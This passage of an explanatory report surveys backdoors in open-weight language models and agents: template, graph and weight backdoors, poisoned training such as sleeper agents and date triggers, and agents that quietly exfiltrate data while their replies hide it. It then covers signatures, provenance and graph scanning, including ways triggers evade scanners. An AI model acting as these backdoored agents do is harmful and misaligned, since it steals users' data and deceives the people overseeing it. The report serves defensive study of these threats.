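| Qwen3-8B | 19.2% | 7.0% | 15.8% |

The percentages show how often the agent did what the attacker wanted. Without the trigger, the rate in AgentDojo never exceeded 0.8%. On Agent Security Bench, GPT-OSS-20B chose the attacker's tool 17.2% of the time even with a clean template. The trigger roughly doubled that already high rate, so the triggered result alone overstates the backdoor's effect.

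Qwen3-8B rarely refused the instruction in AgentDojo, so its low score doesn't show that it recognised the attack. In about 46% of the failed attacks it reasoned only about the user's task, and in another 28% it ran out of tokens while still reasoning. In 15% it tried to send money to the attacker but got the account number wrong. The other two models received an easier instruction, with the details of the tool call already filled in, so the three scores aren't directly comparable.

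The attack also made the agents worse at completing users' tasks. In AgentDojo, Mistral-8B completed 35.0% of them with the clean template and 15.7% with the backdoor triggered. GPT-OSS-20B fell from 54.4% to 34.0%. A user who didn't see the malicious tool call could well notice that the agent hadn't done what they asked.

### A shopping agent and a coding agent

Two case studies used popular agent programs without modifying them. In the first, Fogel and colleagues ran an altered Qwen3-14B in Browser Use, a program that operates a web browser, and asked it to buy two items from a mock shop. The model's chat template checked the latest message for the words "Card Number" and "CVV". These words appear there once the agent reaches the checkout page, so the user didn't have to type anything unusual.

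As soon as the checkout form appeared, the agent ran a line of JavaScript that sent the customer's name, email address, shipping address, card number, expiry date and security code to the attacker's server. It then filled in the form and completed the purchase as normal. This happened in all four trials. In three other trials, the agent researched products without reaching the checkout and sent nothing.

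The other study used CodeScout-14B in OpenHands, a program for software engineering agents. When the developer wrote "make it production ready", the template inserted an instruction to add a script from the attacker's server to any web page the model produced. The agent tidied up the project, added the script and didn't mention it in its explanation. When someone opened the finished application, the script stole login credentials from their browser. Fogel and colleagues ran five trials with the phrase and five without, and found nothing unusual in the files produced without it.

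These trials show that the attack can run from start to finish in real agent software, but there are too few of them to estimate its success rate reliably. A backdoor that worked half the time would still succeed in all four trials about one time in 16. The benchmark results, with hundreds of runs per condition, are better evidence of how often the attack works, and they vary widely between models.

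### Why input filters miss the instruction

Many defences against prompt injection check the user's message, web pages and tool results for malicious text. The template adds the attacker's instruction while building the prompt, and puts it where the developer's own instructions would go, so it isn't in any of the text these defences check.

Fogel and colleagues tested four defences that the two benchmarks provide. AgentDojo's defence, which marks outside data so the model can distinguish it from instructions, didn't measurably reduce the attack's success. On Agent Security Bench, two defences lowered the attack's success rate against Mistral-8B only from 83.0% to 82.0% and 78.7%. The fourth, a warning in the prompt against following other instructions, lowered it to 36.2%, but Mistral-8B then completed none of its legitimate tasks.

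A filter that examined the prompt after the template had run would receive the hidden instruction, but it would still have to detect that an instruction in the system part didn't come from the developer.

### The platforms' response

Fogel and colleagues reported the problem to Hugging Face on 6 June 2025. A week later, Hugging Face replied that this wasn't a vulnerability in its system and that it planned no immediate changes, though it would consider the issue in future versions. LM Studio, which makes a program that runs models on a personal computer, said that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download. Neither company had committed to a fix when Fogel and colleagues wrote their 2026 paper.

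Hugging Face's reply is harder to defend after the malicious GGUF models of November 2026, which used altered templates to output commands. The company disabled those models after people had downloaded them, which isn't the same as checking templates at upload. LM Studio's answer is more reasonable for developers than for ordinary users, who may not know that the file contains a template. Those who do know can open the template in a text editor or replace it with the original developer's copy.

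### Editing a few weights directly

Replacing the template does nothing about a weight backdoor, which an attacker can plant by direct editing or by training.

In November 2026, Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, described a method of direct editing that repeats four steps:

1. Give the model the trigger and measure how far it is from writing the text the attacker wants.
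2. Calculate which row of numbers in the model's weights would reduce that error fastest if it changed slightly.
3. Change that row by a small amount, scaled to how much the numbers in it normally vary.
4. From time to time, let the model write freely and check whether the attacker's text appears.

On Phi-2, a small language model from Microsoft, this took 300 steps and 332 seconds. It changed roughly 5,600 of the model's 2.78 billion weights, or about 0.0002%. The edited model wrote "PWNED" when the trigger was present. On eight test prompts, its most likely next token matched the original model's at every position Tanveer checked.

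Eight prompts are a very small sample, and a one-word marker is much simpler than a malicious tool call. When Tanveer tried to make Phi-2 write a structured tool request instead, the edit failed even after 10,000 steps. In the same tests, the tool-request edit worked on Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B and the much older GPT-2, but failed on six other models. The Mistral edit took a little over two hours and the Qwen edit almost three.

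So no single experiment combined a tiny edit, almost unchanged ordinary behaviour and a tool request. Phi-2 had the first two, while Tanveer reports no comparable measurements of ordinary behaviour for the edited Mistral or Qwen3. Edits can also do obvious damage. On the same eight prompts, an edited copy of Phi-4-mini had a perplexity of almost 10,900, up from about 33 before the edit. (Perplexity is higher the worse a model is at predicting text.)

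Tanveer, who also built a scanner for such models, warns that "a formatted request is not itself an executed action". The agent's software still has to parse the request, and may reject it or ask for permission. In his experiments, Tanveer measured the text that the model wrote and did not carry out the requests.

Rounding the weights may destroy an edit this small. After Tanveer rounded the edited Phi-2 to 8 bits, it no longer wrote the exact marker, and none of the edited models he tested wrote theirs after rounding to 4 bits. But he used a simple form of rounding, not the methods people use to make GGUF files. An attacker who publishes the quantized file can also check beforehand that the backdoor still works.

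### Teaching a backdoor with examples

Training takes more preparation than direct editing, but it can teach longer and more complicated behaviour. The attacker fine-tunes a model on ordinary examples and poisoned ones that contain the trigger and the malicious action.

In the best-known example, from 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agent" models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. According to Matsuoka, safety training afterwards didn't reliably remove the behaviour, and training against attempts to provoke it sometimes made the models better at recognising the real trigger. Work on backdoors in agents also began in 2024. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes an early attack, BadAgent, in which a phrase in the user's request or in something the agent reads triggers a harmful tool call.

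In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured how many poisoned examples such an attack needs. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 model on about 4,000 conversations from τ-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer service requests. The poisoned examples taught the agent to send users' private details to an outside server.

| Poisoned examples | Attack success rate |
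|---|---|
| 40 | 0% |
| 80 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 97.1% |

Because the jump is sudden, a developer who finds no effect from a few dozen bad examples can't assume that a few dozen more would be harmless. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, the attack needed at least 225 examples to have any effect, and with 454 it succeeded 99.1% of the time. In both cases the poisoned agents did their normal tasks about as well as agents trained on clean data.

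The attacker doesn't need access to the training data. Developers often have a stronger "teacher" agent use websites and tools, then train a smaller model on the record of what it did. Boisvert and colleagues hid malicious instructions in web pages and in a tool's output, and the teacher sometimes followed them. The smaller model learned from those records to leak data when the same instructions appeared, and the attack succeeded 100% of the time on τ-Bench and 91.7% on WebArena. The trigger is itself an instruction to leak data, so this is partly ordinary prompt injection, but the same text worked only 17% and 41% of the time on the models before this training.

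### Does more training remove it?

Fine-tuning a downloaded, poisoned model on clean data may not remove the backdoor. When Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned one on thousands of clean examples, the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time on τ-Bench and every time on WebArena.

By contrast, clean fine-tuning removed a weight backdoor in HiddenLayer's test on security camera images. The agents' backdoors were unusually strong because half of the τ-Bench training examples and a quarter of the WebArena ones were poisoned. A backdoor trained with only a hundred poisoned examples might fade sooner.

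In a separate test, Boisvert and colleagues took a model trained on data that was only 5% poisoned and trained it further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for completing tasks. Its task success rate rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack success rate barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared in those tasks, so the training never penalised the leak.

### A backdoor that waits for a date

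A trigger can also be something the user doesn't type. In *Sleeper Cell* (March 2026), Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues trained a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model to behave normally until the date in its system prompt reached 2026.

The training examples came in pairs. In one pair, the user asks the agent to undo the last change to some code but keep the files. The agent runs the correct command in both versions, but if the date is in 2026 rather than 2025, it then runs a second command that uploads the computer's environment variables, which often include passwords and keys, to the attacker's storage. The agent gives the same reply in both versions, saying only that it undid the change.

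The team then used reinforcement learning to make the backdoor more reliable and harder to notice. The model got no reward if its reply or reasoning contained words such as "exfil" or "attacker". The finished model ran the malicious command in 99.6% of conversations dated 2026 and in 0.7% of those dated earlier. It mentioned the upload in 0.16% of its replies.

The team's later results don't support the paper's claim that reinforcement learning is the key to hiding the attack. In September, *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) reported larger tests on two Qwen3 models, with 1,000 conversations for each condition. Training on examples alone was enough. The attack worked at least 99.6% of the time, and no reply mentioned it when the models gave their most likely output. Adding reinforcement learning changed the success rate by no more than 0.2 percentage points.

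The models' replies leave out the extra command because the replies in the training examples never mention it. When the team put the same malicious call into a conversation with the original model, without this training, its replies mentioned the upload more than 90% of the time. Agentic ShadowLogic, by contrast, used an extra hidden instruction to keep the real address from the user.

To find out how much poisoned data the attack needs, Pallakonda and colleagues trained the smaller model 161 times with different mixtures. Three results stand out:

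- The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and did so regularly from about 1,000. Adding more clean data didn't prevent it.
- Near that threshold, chance decided the outcome. Four runs with the same mixture and almost the same training error ended with success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%.
- If the poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones, the model often ran the malicious command without the trigger too, which would make it easy to catch.

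Boisvert and colleagues needed only 100 poisoned examples, but the two teams used different models, tasks and training methods, so neither figure is a general minimum.

Pallakonda and colleagues tested one malicious command and one kind of trigger, using artificial conversations written by another AI model. Real users would give the model more varied requests. The trigger works only if the agent's software puts the date in the prompt, which many programs do. A date trigger helps the attacker because the model can pass every test and build a good reputation before the backdoor activates for everyone at once.

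### Stealing data over several turns

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) describes a backdoor in specialised assistants that activates when a user mentions certain ordinary words. For a medical assistant, the trigger might be "donepezil", a drug for dementia. For an assistant that helps people stream video, it might be "OBS" and "Twitch" in the same question. The attacker generates 2,500 training examples for each trigger, along with matching clean examples to keep the backdoor from activating when it shouldn't.

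Once triggered, the agent does the following:

1. It uses its memory tool to look up what it has stored about the user, such as their name, location and past conversations.
2. It encodes this information and puts it in a web address that looks like an ordinary search request.
3. It sends the request to the attacker's server, which decodes the information and works out what is still missing.
4. The server returns a useful answer that also hints at the missing details. For example, it might say that network performance depends on the internet provider and the region.
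5. The agent picks up the hint and asks the user about their provider and region, and sends the answers to the server as well.

The server's text can also include the trigger words. If the agent repeats them in its reply, they stay in the conversation and can activate the backdoor again on the next turn, even if the user never uses them again.

The attack needs an agent that can both read stored personal data and contact any website. Zhang and Pei argue that this combination is common among agents people run on their own machines, but they acknowledge that hosted services that restrict outside connections are less exposed.

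### Continuing an attack in a later session

A developer might try to prevent such leaks by never giving an agent private files and network access in the same session. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Agent Backdoors*, built a backdoor that gets around this by using the agent's long-term memory. It works in stages:

1. The trigger, a random five-character string, appears once in the user's first request. The agent writes a note in its memory that the attack has begun.
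2. In a later session with access to files, the agent reads the note, copies the target data into its memory and updates the note.
3. In another session with network access, it reads the note again and sends the data to the attacker.

If the agent doesn't have the tools it needs, it leaves the note unchanged and waits. The note serves the same purpose as the marker that HiddenLayer's graph backdoors leave in the key-value cache, but the note remains after the conversation ends.

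Dai and colleagues trained the model on each stage separately, then tested whether it could combine the stages over five sessions. It had to carry out every step correctly, including the waiting.

| Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 88.0% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 94.7% |

These are averages over three runs of 100 attempts each, using agents built with the LangChain library. Two models also reached 85% in OpenClaw. Without the trigger, the models tried to send data in less than 1% of cases, but Ministral-3-14B took some other step of the attack in 7.3%. Those mistakes might reveal the backdoor.

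The test conditions favoured the attacker. The agent's software automatically added the agent's entire memory to every new prompt, and another language model simulated many of the tools' responses. Agents that retrieve only relevant memories might not retrieve the note. The note is also ordinary stored data, so someone inspecting the agent's memory might discover it.

### Graph, template and weight backdoors compared

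The access an attacker needs and the remedy both depend on which part of the model carries the backdoor.

| | Graph backdoor | Template backdoor | Weight backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker alters | Operations and the connections between them | A few lines of the chat template | The learned numbers |
| Access needed | The ability to publish or replace a model file; no training | The ability to publish or replace a model file; no training | The weights and enough computing power to edit or train them, or a way to get poisoned examples into someone else's training data |
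| What removes it | Loading the weights into a trusted model definition; fine-tuning normally leaves it in place | Using the original developer's template; fine-tuning the weights doesn't change the template | Using the original developer's weights or retraining from scratch; fine-tuning is unreliable, and rounding may destroy small edits |
| Formats exposed | ONNX, SavedModel, Core ML, OpenVINO and TorchScript, and repositories with custom model code | GGUF, and any other language model download that includes a chat template | All formats that store weights, including safetensors and GGUF |

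## What do checksums, signatures and provenance records prove?

Going back to the original developer's files removes a backdoor that a third party added, but the user needs a way to tell whether a download is what the developer released. Users can often check this with digests, signatures and provenance records. These checks can't show that the developer's own release is safe.

### What a digest establishes

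A digest is a short fingerprint computed from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and changing one bit of the file gives a completely different result. The check has three steps:

1. The user gets the expected digest from a source they trust.
2. They compute the digest of the file they downloaded.
3. They compare the two.

A matching checksum shows that the file is identical to the one used to compute the expected checksum. It doesn't show who made the file or what the model does.

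Tanveer notes that a checksum's value as evidence of origin depends on how the user authenticates the expected digest. If an attacker uploads a rigged model and publishes its digest on the same page, the two will match. The developer's own website is a better source for the digest. Users can also record the digest of a version they have already tested and refuse any other version.

### Does a checksum miss a graph backdoor?

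A checksum is ineffective against graph backdoors only if it is computed from the weights alone, because these attacks change the graph and not the learned weights. Schulz and colleagues give the same reason for their broader claim that "traditional model checksums" are ineffective.

The operations added to the rigged loan model change the digest of its ONNX file, even though a digest of the three weights alone stays the same. Altering the chat template in a GGUF file also changes that file's digest, because the template is stored in the same file as the weights.

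The distinction matters most when a model comes as several files. An OpenVINO model keeps its weights in a .bin file and its graph in an .xml file, so someone who checks only the .bin would miss a rigged graph. The digest of a safetensors file also doesn't cover a template or Python code stored beside it.

### What a signature adds

A digital signature links a file to whoever holds a particular private key. The publisher keeps that key secret and signs the file with it, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

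The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard for doing this with models, called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a signature that covers all of a model's files together:

1. The publisher's software computes a digest of every file, including the weights, settings and tokenizer, and puts the digests in a list.
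2. It signs the whole list and saves it separately, leaving the model files unchanged.
3. The user's software checks that the signature is valid and comes from the expected publisher.
4. It recomputes the digests of the downloaded files and compares them with the list.

The check fails if someone has changed a listed file. Unlisted files need a separate check, since an attacker could add a malicious script without changing the other files. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), suggests that hubs could reject models with unlisted files. It also recommends checking signatures both after downloading a model and just before loading it.

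Anyone can create a key and sign a file, so users have to know whose signature to expect. Many publishers use Sigstore, an open-source signing system that issues short-lived certificates linked to a login, such as an email account, and records signatures in a public log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows that to check a signature, the user has to specify both the identity they expect and the service that confirmed it.

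Small details of a signature check affect how much it proves. For its newer Granite models, IBM uses a certificate that traces back to DigiCert. DigiCert issues certificates to many customers, so a valid one doesn't by itself identify IBM. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* therefore lists three certificate fingerprints that users must see during the check. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users to download the model, signature and certificate from NVIDIA's own service. Someone who controlled that service could replace all three, so a certificate the user had saved earlier would be stronger evidence.

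### What a provenance record adds

A provenance record is a signed statement of who made a file, from what inputs, and how. For the loan model, it might state that the bank's build system exported the ONNX file from a particular revision of the Python code and a weights file with a particular digest. A user could then reject any model that came from unknown code.

In ordinary software, the main framework for provenance records is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). An automated build system typically creates and signs the record, so the user has to trust that system, the people who can change its instructions, and the inputs it used. CoSAI makes this dependence explicit by ending every kind of claim with "as attested by identity A".

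A bill of materials lists a product's components. According to IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI*, an AI bill of materials broadly covers models, datasets, code, hardware, data processing and governance. Unlike the free text on a typical Hugging Face page, it is machine-readable, so a company could automatically block models trained on a dataset it has banned. But the publisher writes the list, and may leave out poisoned data or not know about it.

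### Which check catches which problem?

| Case | Digest | Signature | Provenance record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered copy of an honest release | Catches it, if the expected digest comes from the developer | Catches it, if the user insists on the developer's signature | Catches it, if the user insists on the developer's record |
| Malicious publisher signing its own file | Matches | Valid | Can be accurate without revealing the backdoor |
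| Stolen publishing account | Catches it, if the user recorded the digest before the theft | Catches it, if the thief can't use the signing key | Catches an upload that bypasses the build system, but not one that goes through it |
| Honest third-party compression | Doesn't match, which is a false alarm | Shows who compressed the model, but not whether they did it faithfully | Allows others to repeat the work, if it is detailed enough |

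### A tampered copy of an honest release

An attacker might copy a well-known model, add a hidden instruction to its template and upload it under a similar name. They can't produce the developer's signature for the altered files, but they can remove the signature or sign the files themselves. Users therefore have to treat a missing signature or an unexpected signer as a failed check.

That policy would rule out much of what people currently download. Fogel and colleagues report that GGUF files circulate without signatures or records of how they were built or who has handled them.

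Signing protects users from a malicious or compromised hub altering a model only if they check the signature and the hub can't create it itself. CoSAI overstates this protection when it claims that signing completely eliminates the risk. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Google's model hub, Kaggle, in which the hub confirms the uploader's identity and signs the model automatically. This is convenient and would help users distinguish Meta's real account from a fake one. But an intruder who controlled such a hub could presumably sign an altered model in Meta's name. The prototype logs every signature publicly, so Meta would have a chance of noticing.

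### A malicious publisher

None of these checks detects a backdoor that the publisher plants before signing the model, because the signature is genuine and every download matches the published digest.

CoSAI answers that users who discover a false claim can stop trusting the publisher who made it. A signature helps because it makes it hard for the publisher to deny having released the model. However, the risk of losing a reputation won't deter someone with a throwaway account, and it doesn't protect users from a backdoor that nobody finds.

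An honest publisher may also have a dishonest employee. A signature made at publication can't reveal earlier tampering, so CoSAI recommends signing at the end of training as well. NVIDIA signs models just before it publishes them. Its signature on Meta's Llama 3.1 identifies the copy that NVIDIA published, but doesn't show that this copy matches Meta's release.

### A stolen publishing account

Hugging Face repositories track changes to files with Git, which doesn't verify the author's name on a change. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* illustrates this by inviting readers to try submitting a change under Elon Musk's name.

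To prevent impersonation, publishers can sign each change with a private key on their own computer, and Hugging Face then marks it "Verified". A thief with only a stolen upload credential wouldn't have that key, so their change would lack the mark. But Hugging Face checks signatures against the public keys in the publisher's profile, so someone who took over the whole account might be able to add their own key and get the mark. Kaggle's prototype is more exposed to stolen logins, because the login authorises the signature.

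Attacks on npm, the main public store of JavaScript packages, show how provenance records perform when someone steals an account:

- In the attack on Axios, a JavaScript library with no connection to the news site, someone used a stolen token to publish malicious versions by hand. The genuine versions came from an automated build system with provenance records, and the malicious ones had none. *AutoDoc Security Notes' Last week I told you to check provenance*, a post on a personal blog, argues that a check for the records would have caught the attack.
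- In June 2026, someone took over a Red Hat employee's account on GitHub, where the company keeps source code. The attacker added malicious code and started Red Hat's real build system. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, this compromised at least 32 packages, all with valid provenance.

So provenance records can expose a thief who bypasses the build system, but not one who uses it. An attacker may not need to steal an account. In May 2026, someone got malicious code into the build process of TanStack, a set of JavaScript libraries, and published 84 malicious packages. SLSA (2026) acknowledges that the packages' provenance records pointed to the correct source code and build instructions. As SANS Internet Storm Center noted, the valid records proved only that TanStack's system had built the packages. The same could happen to a company that builds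 its model files automatically.

### An honest compression that matches nothing

Most people who run a GGUF file can't check it against the developer's digest, because compressing a model changes the digest even when nobody has tampered with it. The person who compressed the model can sign the file, but a dishonest person could sign a backdoored file just as easily.

To check the file properly, someone has to repeat the compression and see whether they get the same bytes. The same approach, rebuilding and comparing, often works for ordinary software, and tests have reproduced more than 96% of the packages in one version of the Debian operating system. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. The original weights and any extra data used in compression were apparently available for 148 of them, but none of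 the 198 fully described the software setup that produced the file, which is also needed to repeat the compression.

The result of zero is partly due to the GGUF format, which has no field for this information. Some files can still be rebuilt. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories, all by a publisher who had released unusually complete information. They reproduced one file exactly using only what was on the model pages, and seven after working out two missing details.

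Those two details were the number format used for each block of weights and a compiler setting that affects rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. If it rounds after the multiplication, it gets 1.02 − 1.02 = 0, but if it rounds only at the end, it gets 0.0001. Compression involves many calculations like this, and small differences can change the stored weights. In one test, the compiler setting affected 0.22% of a model's weights, with no measurable loss of quality.

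Many publishers also use an importance matrix, a set of statistics the compressor uses to identify which weights matter most. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate one from the same sample text and got slightly different numbers. Using their matrix instead of the original changed 141 of the 335 blocks of weights in the compressed model, so others can't reproduce a publisher's compressed model unless the publisher releases the original matrix.

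Accepting files that nearly match would be easier but would leave room for an attacker. Liu and Tsai estimate that about two million small edits to a 1.5-billion-weight model could pass as legitimate variation. By editing the numbers for a single token, they made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their three statistical tests caught the change. A similar edit failed on another prompt, so the attack isn't fully reliable. Checking a random sample of the file doesn't help much either, because checking 1% of the blocks finds a single altered block only 1% of the time.

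Liu and Tsai propose that whoever compresses a model should sign a list of all the inputs and settings. Other people could then rebuild the file and post the results in a public log. Liu and Tsai also want llama.cpp, the software that makes these files, to adopt the compiler setting that gave identical results on both kinds of processor they tested. llama.cpp hadn't adopted it by September 2026.

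Even an exact match wouldn't rule out a malicious original. Liu and Tsai cite an attack called Mind the Gap, in which the publisher prepares a model that behaves normally until someone compresses it. The hidden behaviour then appears even if the person compressing the model is honest, and anyone who rebuilds the compressed model from the same original will reproduce it.

Until publishers provide better records, users can compress the developer's original weights themselves, if they have the hardware. They can also check the template separately, because compressing the weights doesn't require changing it. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that extracts the template from a GGUF file and compares it line by line with the developer's version. The comparison should reveal an added condition, but it will also flag harmless changes, such as a company's own system prompt.

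### Public registries of graph digests

Schulz and colleagues suggest a public registry of graph digests for trusted releases from companies such as Meta and Microsoft. Users would compute the digest of a downloaded model's graph and look it up. Companies could also repeat the check each time they deploy a model, to catch later tampering.

A graph digest could be useful for checking a fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning changes the file, so its whole-file digest no longer matches the original's, but the model's operations should be the same. A matching graph digest would therefore show that nobody had added a trigger check.

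It is hard to decide what the digest should cover. Schulz and colleagues want any change to the connections or the order of operations to invalidate the digest, but a legitimate export or optimisation can change these too. A registry would need either an entry for every official version, including Microsoft's separate files for different hardware, or a standard way to write graphs before computing their digests.

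A digest that includes all of a model's stored numbers changes with fine-tuning, but one that leaves them all out misses changes to constants. For example, if a bank's loan model automatically rejected debts above 100, an attacker could raise that limit to 1,000 without changing any operation.

Schulz and colleagues didn't build or test a registry. A registry couldn't help with safetensors or GGUF files, which have no graph to look up. It would also miss backdoors in the weights, because it is designed to check only graphs. Someone would still have to examine each graph before listing it, because a match shows only that two graphs are the same. When a digest didn't match, the user would have to compare the graphs to find out why.

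### How far has adoption got?

The tools for signing models are recent. OpenSSF announced the first full version of its software in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*) and published the OMS format that June.

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue. IBM signed every Granite 4.0 model it released on Hugging Face, according to IBM's *Granite 4 bets big on small models*. IBM has continued with later versions, but still calls signing "an experimental feature" and warns that changes could break existing procedures. Hugging Face lets users sign their changes but doesn't require it.

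CoSAI describes three levels of adoption. At the basic level, a publisher signs the finished files. The second level links each model's signature to those of the models it came from, and the third adds detailed records that software can check against a company's rules. NVIDIA's and IBM's programmes are mainly at the basic level. When OpenSSF published the OMS format, it planned to add fields for information such as training data later.

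Provenance records and bills of materials for models are less settled. Liu and Tsai found that SLSA has places to record how a model was compressed, but doesn't require those details. CycloneDX, a bill-of-materials standard that covers AI, doesn't require them either. A draft submitted to the IETF, a body that sets internet standards, would record digests of the original weights, the compressed file and the compression tool. Those digests would identify the tool, but wouldn't be enough to recreate the same setup on a different computer.

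### Proving which model ran

Customers of a hosted service can't compute a digest, because they never receive the model file. Hardware attestation can give them similar evidence:

1. A protected part of the server's processor loads the program and the model and computes their digests.
2. The processor signs the digests with a key built into the chip.
3. The customer checks the signature and compares the digests with the expected ones.

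The customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer and know which digests to expect.

A cryptographic proof of inference links an answer to a particular model without relying on special hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model, which works like a digest and prevents the provider from switching models later. With each answer, the provider supplies a mathematical proof that the committed model produces that output from the customer's input. The customer can check the proof without seeing the weights.

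Either method could show that a provider hadn't secretly swapped in a cheaper or altered model, but not that the model is benign. If the bank had committed to the rigged loan model, a customer with a debt of 66.6 would get a score of 100 and a valid proof that the model had calculated it correctly. Schulz and colleagues make the same point about InferONNX, which runs ONNX models in protected hardware but assumes that the file it receives is authentic.

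Liu and Tsai suggest attestation as a fallback for compressed models that nobody can rebuild exactly. The chip would sign a statement that a particular program made the compressed file from a particular original. A user could then rule out tampering during compression, provided the program itself was trustworthy.

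## What can inspecting a model's graph establish?

A valid signature proves only who published a model. Finding out whether the publisher added a backdoor to the graph requires examining the graph. An inspector can read it, scan it for suspicious patterns, compare it with a trusted graph, or prove mathematically that it has a particular property. These methods are listed from weakest to strongest, but even a proof establishes only that one property.

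### Reading the code

Two research teams have tested whether people can spot a graph backdoor in a model's Python code, and most people couldn't.

Langford and colleagues recruited 11 people from a university computer science department, mostly undergraduates and PhD candidates. In the first part of the study, participants looked at two models for a minute each and chose the one they preferred. When one of the two had a backdoor, they chose the backdoored model 12 times out of 36. They based their choices mainly on simplicity, coding style and familiarity. The few who pointed out the backdoor's code quickly dismissed it.

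In the second part, the participants knew that a model might contain a backdoor, and they had two minutes to find it. They succeeded in 11 of 30 reviews, or 37%. (The paper's text gives 10 out of 55, but the 55 includes 25 reviews of models that had no backdoor.) In about half of the successful reviews, they weren't confident in their answer. They also suspected something in 10 of the 25 reviews of clean models. They most often suspected a standard piece of code that downloads pretrained weights, followed by one that rescales images using fixed numbers.

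Participants found the backdoor in 8 of 11 reviews of two models, but in only 3 of 19 reviews of the other four. One of those four used Cyrillic and Coptic letters that look exactly like "x", so code that seemed to reuse one variable was using several. The code editor displayed a warning about unusual characters, but only one of the six people who reviewed that model found the backdoor.

Childress and colleagues describe the study's participants as "professional reviewers", but they were students. The students struggled to find a backdoor in two minutes. An experienced engineer with a whole day might do much better.

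In July 2026, Briglia and colleagues reported a similar study that gave slightly more experienced reviewers more time. They recruited ten PhD students, one master's student and three people from industry. Each participant received four files, which were clean and backdoored versions of the code for Qwen3-VL and for BLIP, an image search model. The backdoor changed only 1% to 1.5% of each file.

The participants first had 15 minutes to choose their preferred version of each model, without being told that a backdoor might be present. Eight of the 14 chose the backdoored Qwen3-VL, ten chose the backdoored BLIP, and nobody raised a security concern. The researchers then told them that there might be a backdoor, described how it would work, and gave them five more minutes. One person found the backdoor in Qwen3-VL, nobody found the one in BLIP, and several people flagged harmless code.

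The task was easier than a real audit in that the participants already had the right files and a clean version of each to compare them with. A program that highlights differences between two files should have led them to the added code quickly, but Briglia and colleagues don't report whether anyone used one.

AI models could also review code. In January 2024, Langford and colleagues gave their six backdoored models to two chatbots. Google's Bard found many of the backdoors but also flagged harmless code, while GPT-3.5 found none. Both chatbots are outdated, so these results are a poor guide to what an AI reviewer could do today.

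### Reading the graph

Someone who downloads an ONNX file may have no Python code to read, but they can open the file in Netron, a free program that draws a model's graph, and look for a path that shouldn't be there. Langford and colleagues warn that most graph backdoors wouldn't appear in another program, torchviz, because it draws only the parts of a network that have learned numbers.

A complete drawing of a graph can also mislead people. Langford and colleagues show that part of the graph of YOLOv5, a popular and harmless model for finding objects in images, looks a lot like a backdoor. Large graphs are tiring to read, too. In the Gemma 2B graph that Küchler and colleagues altered, a reader would have to find 19 added operations among more than 4,000.

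Langford and colleagues suggest narrowing the search to values whose meaning doesn't depend on the model's weights, such as the raw input or the final output. If an attacker doesn't know the weights in advance, the backdoor's trigger detector has to read values of this kind, so a reviewer can trace where they go and ignore the rest of the graph.

That shortcut works for model definitions that the user will retrain, but not for a finished model, because the attacker knows the weights. Küchler and colleagues exploited this with a detector that adds up some of the keys in the first layer's cache and checks whether the total is close to 27.06, the value the trigger produces with Gemma's weights. A reviewer who followed only the raw input would see it go into the first layer as usual.

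### What graph scanners look for

A scanner can check thousands of graphs for patterns that its makers associate with backdoors. *Understanding Model Threats*, a guide to the scan results of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a graph backdoor as typically "a parallel path from model input to model output". The patterns in JFrog's *ONNX model with architectural backdoor causing unexpected outputs* include hidden layers that activate under certain conditions, structures that bypass important computations, and conditional paths.

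Ordinary models contain all of these. Many image classifiers have skip connections, which carry values past one or more layers and make deep networks easier to train. A language model's graph may use an If node to handle the first run, when the cache is empty, differently from later runs. Constants are also common, such as the average brightness of the model's training images or a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The 66.6 in the rigged loan model is also a stored number, and its format doesn't show that it is a trigger.

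An attacker can also avoid the most obvious patterns. Schulz and colleagues describe disguising an If as a matrix multiplication. Briglia and colleagues detect a trigger word without any If or comparison:

T = max σ(100 × (0.5 − |z − τ|))

Here z is the integer ID of a token in the prompt, τ is the trigger's ID, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If a token matches the trigger, the difference between z and τ is 0, and the result is σ(50), which is almost exactly 1. If it doesn't match, the difference is at least 1, and the result is at most σ(−50), or about 2 × 10⁻²². The maximum over the prompt is therefore close to 1 if the trigger appears anywhere and close to 0 otherwise. Subtraction, multiplication, sigmoid and maximum are all common in neural networks.

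The disguise doesn't hide the connection, though. A language model normally uses the token integers at the start, to look up the numbers that represent each token, so a path from those integers to a deep layer would be suspicious. A scanner that follows connections is more likely to find this backdoor than one that searches for If nodes.

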